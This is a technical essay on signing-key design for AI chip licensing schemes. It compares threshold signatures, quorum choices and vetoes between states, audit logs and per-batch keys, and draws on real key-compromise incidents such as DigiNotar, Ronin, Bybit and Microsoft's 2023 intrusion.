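3. Each holder hashes the public key, the licence, the list and its own identifying number to get a binding factor, *b*. It works out the other holders' binding factors in the same way, combines all the commitments into a single point *R*, and calculates the challenge *c*.
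4. Each holder returns *d* + *be* + *cws*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is its share and *w* is a weight that depends on which holders are taking part. It then deletes *d* and *e*.
5. The coordinator adds up the parts to get *z* and checks the finished signature against the public key.

The earlier example of secret sharing shows why this works. The secret was 7, and the first and third holders had shares of 10 and 5, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Their weights are 7 and 5, so the weighted shares are 70 and 25, or 4 and 3 modulo 11, which add up to the secret. Suppose the challenge is 2 and the holders' random numbers, after combining *d* and *be*, are 5 and 4. The first holder returns 5 + 2 × 4 = 13, or 2, and the third returns 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The sum of these is 12, or 1. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 5 + 4 = 9 would have got the same result, since 9 + 2 × 7 = 23, which is also 1.

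The coordinator sees the 2 and the 10, but it cannot work out either share from them because it doesn't know the random numbers. A dishonest coordinator can refuse to pass messages on, but it cannot sign anything itself.

The binding factor prevents a forgery that threatened earlier methods. In those methods, a dishonest holder could open many signing sessions at once, choose his own commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the honest holders' parts into a signature on a message they never approved. In FROST, any change to the message or the list of commitments changes every binding factor, so parts from different sessions cannot be combined into a valid signature.

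Single signers are advised to use deterministic ECDSA, which calculates the secret random number from the key and the message, but doing this in a group signing with FROST would be dangerous. A dishonest holder could request the same licence three times, changing only its own commitments. The honest holder would use the same *d* and *e* each time, while the binding factor and the challenge changed. The three answers would give three equations with three unknowns (*d*, *e* and the honest holder's share), so the dishonest holder could calculate all of them. Connolly and colleagues therefore have each holder mix 32 new random bytes with its share every time. A holder may back up its share but never the numbers waiting to be used in the second round, because the module could use the same numbers again each time staff restored the backup.

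The specification lets the user choose how to create the shares. A trusted dealer can generate the key and divide it, but then the whole key exists for a while on the dealer's machine. Alternatively, each holder can generate a random secret, divide it among all the holders, and add up the pieces it receives. The key is the sum of the secrets, and nobody ever knows it. A licence authority would have good reason to accept the extra complexity, since a copy of the key made during setup would work for as long as the chips do.

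Some versions of FROST produce signatures that any standard checker for Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type signature, will accept. The chip would therefore need only an ordinary Ed25519 circuit in place of the ECDSA circuit in Petrie's main design. Petrie says that other public-key algorithms could replace ECDSA, so this change is possible if the authority decides on it before the chip design is final.

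### Why ECDSA is harder to share

An ECDSA signature also uses a secret random number, here called *u*. The main part of the signature is

*u*⁻¹(*m* + *rx*),

where *x* is the private key, *m* is the message digest, *r* is a public number derived from *u*, and *u*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *u*. Unlike Schnorr's formula, this one multiplies two secrets, *u*⁻¹ and *x*.

Suppose two holders each have a share of both secrets, so that *u*⁻¹ = *a*₁ + *a*₂ and *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The product *u*⁻¹*x* is *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₁*x*₂ + *a*₂*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂. The first holder can calculate *a*₁*x*₁ alone, and the second can calculate *a*₂*x*₂. But calculating either middle term requires a number from each holder, and neither may show theirs to the other.

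Many products solve this with Paillier encryption, which allows arithmetic on an encrypted number. The first holder encrypts *a*₁ and sends it to the second, who multiplies the encrypted number by *x*₂, adds a random mask and sends back the result. The first decrypts it and gets *a*₁*x*₂ plus the mask, while the second keeps the mask. They have divided the term between them without revealing *a*₁ or *x*₂. This is safe only if each holder proves that its messages are properly formed, because a holder who sends a malformed one may learn something from the reply.

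In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks, a company that sells this kind of software, showed that competing products had omitted some of these checks. The products protected cryptocurrency wallets at more than a dozen providers. In one family of protocols, the software did not check that a holder's Paillier key was built only from large prime numbers. A dishonest holder could submit a key with many small factors, and each signature then revealed a little of the other holders' secrets. In the worst cases, 16 signatures were enough to work out the whole key. A flaw in a protocol for two holders revealed one bit of the key with each attempted signature, so an attacker could recover the whole key after 256 attempts. The same month, the security firm Verichains presented other attacks that also recovered the whole key.

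Fireblocks had a commercial interest in its rivals' mistakes, but the vendors accepted the findings and fixed the software. The attacks all required control of one holder, but they reduced the quorum from *k* to one without the other holders noticing. A wallet might take months to make 256 signatures, but a licence authority signing 23,000 licences a second would make that many in about a hundredth of a second.

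Official standards do not yet offer much help with threshold schemes. In January 2026, NIST published the final version of its first call for them, which invited cryptographers to submit detailed specifications and working software for public analysis. The call covers ECDSA and Schnorr-type signatures, among others. NIST plans to base recommendations on the results, but it is not publicly known to have approved a threshold scheme yet, so an authority that adopted one now would have to rely on its own reviewers.

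If the chip has to use ECDSA, multisignatures are probably the safer choice, since each holder can use an ordinary HSM and established software. They also work with any algorithm, including quantum-resistant ones, whose keys are generally harder to split among holders. If the designers can choose the algorithm, FROST is much simpler than threshold ECDSA and still allows holders to be replaced.

An authority could also combine the methods. The chip might store three public keys, one for each of three countries, and require signatures from two. Each country could use FROST to divide its private key among several domestic bodies. It could then replace those bodies when its government reorganised, and the chip would still require signatures from two countries.

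### Choosing *k* and *n*

A thief needs *k* shares to sign. The holders can no longer sign once *n* − *k* + 1 shares are lost, because fewer than *k* remain. Raising *k* therefore makes theft harder but increases the risk that lost shares will prevent the holders from signing.

If thefts are independent and each share has probability *p* of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets the quorum is the sum of

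C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* shares from *n*. The chance of loss comes from the same formula, starting from *n* − *k* + 1 instead of *k*. For two of three shares and a 5% risk, theft has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.725%.

The table assumes that each share has a 5% risk of theft and a separate 5% risk of loss. The last column covers the more ordinary problem of holders being out of reach, and assumes that each holder is offline 1% of the time, at random.

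| Shares needed | Theft of the quorum | Permanent loss | Time each year with too few holders online |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single key | 5% | 5% | 3.7 days |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.6 hours |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14% | 10.8 days |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 5 minutes |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 8.6 hours |

Requiring everyone to sign gives excellent protection against theft, but makes loss almost three times as likely as with a single key. It would also leave the authority unable to sign for nearly 11 days a year. Requiring three of five parties to sign improves on a single key by a wide margin in every column.

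A simple majority makes the two risks equal only because the table gives each share the same chance of theft as of loss. With threshold signatures or multisignatures, each holder can keep an encrypted backup of its own share, which makes loss less likely and theft somewhat more likely. If all the holders had good backups, an authority might reasonably require four of the five shares to sign instead of three.

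The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study these methods, held its 2025 leadership election through an online system that encrypted the ballots. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and IACR required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. In November one trustee permanently lost his part, and nobody could decrypt the result. IACR held the election again and changed the rule to require any two of the three parts.

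The trustees needed their key shares to decrypt votes, but a licence authority that needed three shares to sign licences would also be unable to continue if it lost one. Unlike the election's organisers, it could not recover by holding another vote.

### When one intrusion takes several shares

The figures above assume that the holders fail independently. Suppose an authority requires three of five shares, but the same administrator looks after two of them. A thief who gets into that administrator's systems needs only one more share. The chance of theft rises from 0.12% to 0.7%, the same as when two of three shares are required. The chance of loss rises by the same amount if the administrator would lose both shares at once.

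The Ronin theft of March 2022 shows how several signing keys can end up in one place. Ronin is a network for the online game *Axie Infinity*, and its "bridge" held players' cryptocurrency while they used the network. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators. If each validator's key had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least five would have been about one in 30,000.

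But the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of players and investors. In November 2021 the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Attackers who broke into Sky Mavis could therefore get all five signatures. They took cryptocurrency then worth roughly $600 million. The company noticed six days later, when a customer could not make a withdrawal.

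A licence authority would also be tempted to delegate. Signing billions of licences a day is expensive, and a small regulator might let a larger partner run its module. The authority would need to count how many organisations actually control the keys, and check regularly that temporary permissions have ended. It would probably take longer than Sky Mavis did to discover a theft, because forged licences leave no trace in its own records.

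In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing a signing key. Bybit kept a large reserve in a multisignature wallet, and several people, including the chief executive, had to approve each transfer. They used a web page supplied by another company, Safe. The hackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page so that it showed the approvers a routine transfer while their signing devices received a transaction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The devices did not display the transaction in a form that was easy to understand, and the approvers all signed it. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, as it had with Ronin.

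The quorum failed because all the approvers relied on the same page to show them what they were signing. A licence authority's holders would be in a similar position if each signed whatever the coordinator sent. Each holder needs its own copy of the list of approved chips, and its own software to check every request against it. Ideally, different teams would write the software, so that one compromised supplier could not mislead all the holders.

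Petrie's main design makes this check difficult because holders cannot tell which chip a random nonce came from, and five holders could learn no more from it than one. In his counter-based variant, the nonce includes the block's identity number, so each holder could at least look up the block before signing. With random nonces, the chip would have to identify itself in some other way that the holders could verify.

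### Choosing the holders

In his 2024 firmware proposal, Petrie suggests that a licence might need signatures from several regulators, perhaps two thirds of those approved. He adds that this is more than a technical decision, because it depends on which organisations are responsible for regulating AI chips.

With nine regulators, a two-thirds rule requires six signatures, so any four regulators can block a licence by refusing to sign. In general, if *k* of *n* holders must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a licence. If that many holders lose their keys, no licence can be issued either, because a lost key and a refusal both leave a signature missing.

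The most detailed discussion of such vetoes concerns a related proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor. This guarantee processor can see the data going in and out, and can confirm claims about how the owner uses the chip or enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The processor might also stop the chip unless the owner installs new firmware about every three months.

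The proposal included shared approval from the start. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, suggests using multisignatures to renew the firmware. A longer report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), would let each update change the list of approvers and the number of signatures required. This provides a way to replace key holders, but it also means that anyone who controlled *k* keys for a day could sign an update removing all the other holders. The report leaves open what to do about stolen or deleted keys, and what follows from letting the list of approvers change.

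Requiring more signatures for more serious changes is a partial answer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a supermajority for updates to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. A licence authority could likewise use a small quorum for routine renewals and a larger one for changing who holds the keys.

### Vetoes between states

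*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses options for approving new rules. In the basic arrangement, a small set of major states or blocs must all sign each new version, so any one of them can block a change. Each version expires after perhaps three months, which forces owners to install the next one. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the old one, which prevents a single state from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

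Extensions allow a different kind of cheating. If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, a state could agree to stricter ones and then secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. The chips there would not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority to sign makes this harder, but if there are only three blocs, two of them could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie also consider signing devices that number everything they sign, so that a state could not produce two conflicting versions, but leave the details to further research.

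The alternative is to give each state one or more votes and require *k* of the *n* votes to approve a change. A state with too few votes to block a change would have to fear that the others might, for instance, adopt a rule that slowed down a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. A veto takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes, rather than the *n* − *k* they give. With five votes and a quorum of three, two refusals still leave three willing signers.

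A veto over licences is more dangerous than a veto over rules. An old rule can stay in force if the key holders cannot agree on a new one, but if they cannot agree on licences, the chips stop working as soon as their allowances run out, which could be within a day.

Some states might still want that power. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that AI development could have existential consequences for everyone, so it should continue only with the consent of all the major parties. They also argue that a country with a strong army but weak AI may feel pressure to attack while it still has the military advantage. A lasting say over how rivals use their chips might relieve that pressure. If a country claimed to have lost chips it had really moved to a secret data centre, the other key holders could refuse to license them.

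But a veto also gives each holder leverage over the others. A state could demand trade concessions in return for its signature, or withhold it at the start of a military crisis, when its rival most needed computing power. Aarne and Petrie are particularly concerned that a state could find a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuse to sign for anyone else, leaving only its own chips running. A country that feared this would have good reason to secretly stockpile chips that need no licence, which would undermine the agreement.

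The damage would be smaller if chips without a licence slowed down or fell back to limited uses instead of stopping. Aarne and Petrie discuss permanent baseline rules that would prevent anyone from blocking small-scale computing. They expect this to be technically very difficult in early versions. The baseline software would also need great care, because the key holders could not force owners to install a fix for a security flaw.

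For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a set of major states should be enough, so all of them would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. That protects owners from political pressure, but it does very little against theft, because a thief would need only one key. With five states and a 5% risk for each key, there is a 23% chance that somebody steals at least one. Any of the five could also license its own secret data centre, so the scheme could restrain only outsiders.

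No choice of quorum can satisfy two rivals completely. If a country can license its own chips alone, the scheme doesn't bind it, but if it needs its rival's signature, the rival can stop its data centres by refusing to sign. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and an agreement to limit imports of advanced chips to states with certified regulation. If such an agency held the third share in a two-of-three quorum, neither rival could block the other's licences or secretly license its own chips without help.

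The agency would then decide every dispute, so both rivals would try to influence it. Each rival would also hold one share already and need to steal only one more. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen, a rival has an almost 10% chance of getting at least one of the other two, while an outsider has a 0.7% chance of getting the two it needs. With five shares and a quorum of three, a rival that held one share would have to steal two of the other four, and its chance of doing so would be 1.4%. It would also need two allies to block a licence. But both rivals would have to accept that the other three holders could license chips over their objections.

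## Issuing licences at scale and noticing misuse

The holders of the signing key's shares will have to sign far too often to read what they sign. Petrie assumes 1,000 security blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block, so the authority would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. His five-year total of 36 trillion signatures is mistaken, and a system designed around it would have ten times the necessary capacity. If one signature could cover all the blocks on a chip, about 23 a second would be enough.

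Existing hardware can sign this fast. Thales advertises more than 20,000 elliptic-curve signatures a second for its fastest Luna network HSM, so two could handle the average load. The small YubiHSM 2 that CalyxOS uses needs about 73 milliseconds per signature, according to its maker. Two of those could barely keep up with one signature per chip, and one signature per block would require about 1,700.

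Threshold signing is slower. In published tests of threshold ECDSA on ordinary servers, each signature took a few milliseconds when the holders shared a local network, and far longer when they were on different continents. Distance delays each licence but doesn't limit how many can be signed per second, because the holders can work on thousands at once. If each signature took three milliseconds of processor time, every holder would need about 70 processor cores to sign 23,000 licences a second. Running the protocol in HSMs is a harder problem, because most cannot run it inside the tamper boundary without custom software.

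Average demand also understates peak demand. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips loses power for a minute. Every block restarts with no allowance, and together they produce 100 million new nonces. At 23,000 signatures a second, the authority would need 72 minutes to answer them, even if it served no other customers. With one signature per chip, a single fast HSM would need about five seconds.

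An authority that signed for every block would therefore need several spare modules at each site, and each live module holds another copy of the key. If each copy has the same 1% yearly risk of theft used earlier for backups, the chance that a thief gets the key from at least one of six modules in a given year is almost 6%.

People could not check each licence, however much hardware the authority had. Even with one request per chip, two million would arrive every day. An official who spent a minute on each could handle 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the authority would need more than 4,000 officials on duty daily, and they would soon approve every request without really checking it.

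### One signature for many nonces

A hash tree lets one signature cover many nonces. Suppose four blocks send nonces A, B, C and D. A computer hashes each nonce, then hashes the results for A and B together and those for C and D together. It hashes those two results into a single number, the root of the tree, and the authority signs only the root. The block that sent C receives the signature, the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and its own position in the tree. With these and its own nonce, it can recompute the root and check the signature. If its nonce had not been in the tree, the recomputed root would not match the signed one.

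*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies an experimental internet protocol that works this way. The server sends devices the approximate time in a signed reply, and each device includes a nonce in its request so that it can recognise an old reply. Because signing takes a lot of computation, the server gathers many requests into one hash tree and signs only the root. The protocol allows up to 32 hashes between a request and the root, enough for 4.3 billion requests. By default, the server program *roughenough* puts at most 64 requests under one signature.

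A chip with 1,000 blocks needs a tree of ten levels, which has 1,024 places. Each block would receive ten hashes, or 320 bytes, along with the signature. The chip could build the tree itself and send out only the 32-byte root, instead of the roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces in Petrie's design. Operators of isolated data centres would probably welcome sending out less data.

An authority that receives only a root cannot count the nonces under it. An owner could put the blocks of fifty smuggled chips into a deeper tree and get them all licensed with one signature. Each block should therefore require exactly ten hashes, which leaves 24 spare places per signature, far too few to run another chip.

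The main addition to the checking circuit is a hash function. Standard ECDSA signs a hash of the message, so a block may already contain a hash circuit and need only some control logic and a little memory. If not, a compact circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, takes around 10,000 gates, which would roughly double the size of the block. Ten thousand of these larger blocks would occupy about 1% of a chip like the H100. A designer could save the space by checking the signature once per chip and passing the result to the blocks, but an attacker would then have only one circuit to defeat.

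The authority could also combine chips and sign once a second for all of them. This seems unwise, because one false signature could then license a whole data centre. Ordinary HSMs can already keep up with signing once per chip, and the signatures are easy to count because there is one for each renewal.

### A root key and issuing keys

Roughtime also uses a separate key for routine signing. As Ladd and Dansarie describe it, the server's long-term key signs a small certificate containing a temporary public key and the earliest and latest times at which devices should trust it. The server signs its responses with the temporary key, so the long-term key can stay offline. A licence authority could similarly keep a root key in a safe and use it only to certify issuing keys. The root's public key would go into mask ROM.

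Each block would then check the root key's signature on the certificate and the issuing key's signature on the licence. It can use the same ECDSA circuit for both, with 64 bytes of extra memory to hold the issuing public key between the two checks. This takes twice as long as checking one signature, which hardly matters once or twice a day.

The arrangement makes losing an issuing key much less dangerous, because the authority can certify another. It could also certify spares in advance and leave them in sealed modules at other sites, so that nobody has to fetch the root key before the chips' allowances run out.

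Protecting against theft is harder, because a block without a clock can't tell whether a certificate has expired. Roughtime has a related problem, because the device checks the certificate against the time in the server's reply. Someone who stole an expired temporary key could therefore put an old date in the reply. Devices can guard against this by querying several servers. But a smuggled chip receives only what the smuggler sends it, and the smuggler would send the old certificate along with licences signed by the stolen key.

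Petrie's counter-based block could enforce a limit without a clock. Its nonce includes a count of the licences the block has used, and the block cannot lower that count. For example, the root key could certify an issuing key only for licences 401 to 430 on one production batch of chips. A thief who stole that issuing key could give each chip in the batch at most thirty licences, enough for about a month's use. Honest owners would move to the next issuing key as their chips' counts rose. Some chips would restart more often and reach higher counts sooner, so several issuing keys would have to be in use at once.

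To enforce this, the block would need only permanent memory for its count and a few comparisons. As with all counter-based blocks, an attacker may be able to stop the count from advancing.

### An hour, a day or a month

The length of a licence determines how long chips can run when the authority is unavailable, and how long they can keep running after it decides to stop them. The table assumes a million chips in continuous use, with owners renewing at different times and only when their allowance runs out. It uses the October rental price of $2.74 an hour. Petrie's two licences a day would correspond to twelve-hour licences, or to daily licences with frequent restarts.

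| | One hour | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures a second, one per block | 278,000 | 11,600 | 390 |
| Signatures a second, one per chip | 278 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Cost of an eight-hour outage | $21 million | $3.7 million | $0.1 million |
| Last chip stops after a refusal | 1 hour | 1 day | 30 days |
| Average work left to 10,000 chips after a refusal | 5,000 chip-hours | 120,000 chip-hours | 3.6 million chip-hours |

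Hourly licences would let the authority stop chips quickly in an emergency, but any small fault at the authority would stop them too. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. A similar outage at the authority would stop every chip on an hourly licence, while chips on daily licences would keep running if their owners had renewed half a day before expiry.

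Monthly licences would give the authority ample time to repair a network or restore a key. However, halfway through the month, a data centre of 10,000 chips would still have 3.6 million licensed chip-hours left, and an owner who had just renewed would have twice as many. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, released in December 2024. A monthly licence may therefore expire too late to stop a dangerous training run.

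Even a month-long licence does not cover every break in communication. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut Tonga's undersea cable, and the repair took about five weeks. Remote sites need the satellite links or couriers that Petrie suggests, however long their licences last. A long licence also does not help after a power failure, because a security block loses its allowance when it restarts.

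A day is probably the best general choice for security blocks, if the authority can restore its service within the half-day that careful owners keep in reserve. The period can vary by owner. Petrie's block adds a fixed amount of work for each licence, so the authority could let a hospital collect seven licences in a row and limit a less trusted owner to one.

Some types of block limit how often licences can be issued. Petrie sketches one that uses no cryptography and stores 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each nonce selects 50 of them, so each licence reveals part of the secret. To make the secret last, he assumes monthly licences, about 100 over five years with some restarts. A chip could combine these blocks with cryptographic ones that need daily licences. The daily blocks would stop the chip soon after licences ended, and the monthly blocks would still stop it eventually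 if someone broke the cryptography.

The firmware design lets owners hoard licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after the chip has provided signed evidence that it used the last ones. A security block cannot store licences, but an owner could still build up a large allowance by renewing repeatedly in one day. The designer could prevent this by capping the allowance.

### Deciding and signing

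Since software has to approve the licences, the authority should at least keep that software separate from the signing key. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* proposes this separation for certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the public keys of websites. One component receives the request, checks who is asking and applies the rules, and another controls the signing key. Each runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running.

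Before signing, the signing component checks that the right program made the decision, that the approval is recent, that the request is of a permitted kind, and that the stated facts match the evidence. An intruder who controlled the deciding component would therefore still be limited in what he could get signed. Unmitigated Risk acknowledges that current enclaves have weaknesses, and it argues for a design rather than reporting on a working service. Separating the two components would still be useful on two ordinary computers with different administrators.

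The decision to issue a chip licence would depend on a register listing each chip, its owner, its location and the terms of its approval. People can realistically control this register. If a million chips are in use and last five years on average, about 200,000 new ones arrive each year in some 25,000 servers, or around 100 servers per working day. Servers usually arrive several at a time, and two officials could check each consignment against the maker's records. A quorum could approve new owners. The software would then renew licences only for chips on the register.

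The signing component should also enforce rate limits, because an intruder in the deciding component could switch off any limits kept there. A limit on the total number of licences is too crude. Suppose the authority allows 5% more licences than a million registered chips need, to cover restarts. With random nonces, which do not identify the chip, that margin would be enough for 50,000 smuggled chips. To keep the number below the 10,000 chips that concern Petrie, the margin would have to be under 1%, and the restarts after a power cut at one large data centre would exceed that.

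The limit therefore has to apply to each chip, which requires the chip to prove its identity. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already hold a secret for this purpose, and Fleet Intelligence uses it. The chip could sign its request with that secret (attestation), and the signing component could refuse a fourth request from the same chip in one day. Someone who extracted the secret from a chip that needed only one licence a day could then obtain two more for smuggled chips. To run 10,000 smuggled chips, they would have to extract the secrets from 5,000 such chips.

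This identity check would depend on the chip's firmware, which collects the nonces and requests the signature. Forged firmware could submit nonces from another chip. The blocks would still not run without a valid licence, but the authority might be issuing it for the wrong chip.

An owner could also cheat without forging anything, by moving registered chips to a forbidden site and forwarding their genuine requests from the old address. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any chips it could not find. Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If 5% of the chips in a large data centre are missing, checking 59 chosen at random from the register gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, inspectors have to check about 300 for the same chance.

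### DigiNotar's broken test

Attackers got into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, through its network, even though it kept its keys in an HSM inside a highly secured room. Unmitigated Risk, written by someone who did some consulting for the company in the 1990s, describes anti-tank obstacles from the Second World War still standing around the data centre.

Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigators' final report, dates the first break-in to DigiNotar's public web servers to 17 June 2011. On 1 July the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on 10 July he produced his first false certificate. As far as the investigators could establish, he did not take a key out of the HSM. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and some keys were active during the intrusion. The servers used these keys to sign routine lists of withdrawn certificates, so the intruder could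 use them too. DigiNotar had no record of when anyone had inserted the cards.

DigiNotar discovered the misuse through an automatic test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with the administrative records in its back office. The test had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July, it reported a mismatch. The company withdrew the false certificates it could find and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the incident.

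DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate for Google's websites. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that his Chrome browser had shown him because the certificate failed Chrome's extra checks on Google's certificates. By then an attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept Google traffic. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month of the warning.

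Fox-IT's *Interim Report* explains that nobody could say how many false certificates there were because the serial number of the false Google certificate did not appear in DigiNotar's own system. Most of the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and he had altered some of the logs, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the service that tells browsers whether a certificate is still valid, so that it approved only certificates on a list of known good ones.

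A licence authority could compare its log of signatures with its record of approvals. Every signature should have a matching approval, and a computer can easily check two million pairs a day. Different administrators should control the two records, and the signing module should send its log to a machine whose records the module cannot alter. Staff should also test the alarm, for example by having the module sign a harmless dummy nonce each day without an approval. If nobody receives a warning, the comparison has stopped working.

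Before accepting a certificate, browsers could check it with DigiNotar, which kept a list of good certificates. The log of these checks later showed where the victims were. A chip that works offline can't check a licence against such a list, so there is no similar log to reveal misuse.

### Microsoft's key from 2016

In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. They used it to forge tokens, the signed messages that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's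 checks let it open government accounts as well.

The State Department noticed first, through an alarm called Big Yellow Taxi that its security staff had written to watch for unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. It had been wrong before, and the activity it reported on 16 June could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that someone else was signing with its key.

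Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the theft happened. Nine months later it still did not know how or when the intruders got the key, because it lacked the necessary logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends recording every access to such keys and keeping the records for as long as each key is in use and at least two years afterwards. A licence authority that used a root key for five years would have to keep that key's logs for at least seven.

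The stolen key should have been out of use by then. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about the key's age. The authority will probably be tempted to put off replacing its issuing keys too, since a mistake during a changeover could stop chips. It should automate the changeover, rehearse it, and have an alarm for any issuing key still in use after its planned end.

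The Cyber Safety Review Board also recommends that cloud companies log each token when they issue it and check the log whenever someone presents one. A forged token fails even if its signature is valid, because it is not in the log. This works because tokens are checked by the company's own servers, which are always online. Google had reworked much of its login system in this way after an earlier Chinese intrusion in 2009. The Board accepts that conventional HSMs may be impractical at some volumes, but still wants the keys kept in isolated systems. With one signature per chip, a licence authority would stay well within an HSM's capacity.

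In both cases, the target of the forgeries found what the key's owner had missed. The Gmail user and the State Department could see signs of the attack on their own screens and had every reason to complain. But the recipient of a forged chip licence wants it, so they keep quiet about it.

### Logs, counts and silent chips

The authority can make its records harder to falsify by publishing them in an append-only log. Engineers at Google developed such logs for website certificates after the DigiNotar affair. The log's operator adds the hash of each new entry to a hash tree and regularly signs the root. Anyone who has kept an old root can ask for a short proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one, so the operator cannot delete or change an entry unnoticed. Since 2018, Chrome has required proof that new certificates are in such logs.

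For chip licences, the log would record one 32-byte hash for each signature. Two million signatures a day would take up 64 megabytes, or about 23 gigabytes over a year. Publishing only hashes would hide which companies were running which chips, although random data would have to be added before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. Auditors with access to the register could match every entry to an approval.

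Checking the log would expose an intruder who used the authority's signing module, provided that the module logs every signature automatically. A thief with a copy of the key could sign licences without logging them. To prevent this, the chip could require a second signature, from the log's operator, before it accepted a licence. A thief would then need the operator's key too. This is in effect a two-out-of-two quorum, so losing either key would stop the chips.

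Counting licence requests can help reveal when chips have left the system. If 10,000 of a million chips stop requesting renewals, requests fall by 1%. But broken chips also stop requesting renewals. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 220 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs or their memory. If every such fault destroyed a chip, a million chips would lose about 250 a day. A smuggler who removed 50 a day for 200 days would raise the daily loss by only a fifth. The authority could keep each dead chip on the register until its owner hands it in, which would make it harder to pass off a smuggled chip as broken.

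Attestation adds details that the chip has recorded, such as its firmware version and how many licences it has used. Petrie suggests that security blocks could also keep a joint log, signed by each block, of the computations they have allowed. The authority could compare this log with the licences it had issued. If a chip had done 400 days' work but the authority had issued it only 300 daily licences, somebody else must have signed the other 100. In the counter-based design, the permanently set bits in each block give a similar tally that the owner cannot erase.

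These comparisons would catch an owner who used forged licences on registered chips and later had to present those chips for inspection. They would not detect forged licences on a hidden chip, because its owner gets licences from the thief and doesn't need to send an attestation. The chip may have recorded every forged licence it used, but the authority can read that record only after finding the chip.

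## Separate keys for batches of chips, and replacing a stolen key

Forged licences on hidden chips may go unnoticed for years, so the authority should limit in advance how many chips can be run with a single stolen key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. Each chip would accept only licences signed with its own batch's key.

### How many keys a million chips need

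Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. An authority with a million chips needs at least 101 keys for each key to cover fewer than 10,000. Suppose it creates 125 keys, each for a batch of 8,000 chips.

A thief with one of these keys could usually unlock far fewer than 8,000 chips, because honest owners have most of the batch. If smugglers had diverted 5% of each batch, one key would unlock 400 smuggled chips. But a thief who knew which key he could get might buy chips from that batch. A state might already own most of a batch if the maker had sold chips in the order it made them.

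The maker can prevent this by supplying every large customer from all the batches. A country with 100,000 of the million chips would then have about 800 from each batch, and would have to steal 13 keys to run 10,000 chips. Mixing the batches also spreads the harm when the authority loses a key. A data centre with chips from only one batch might stop completely, while one with chips from all 125 would lose less than 1% of them. The eight chips in a server should still come from the same batch, because if they were mixed, one lost key would disable a chip in about 6% of the servers.

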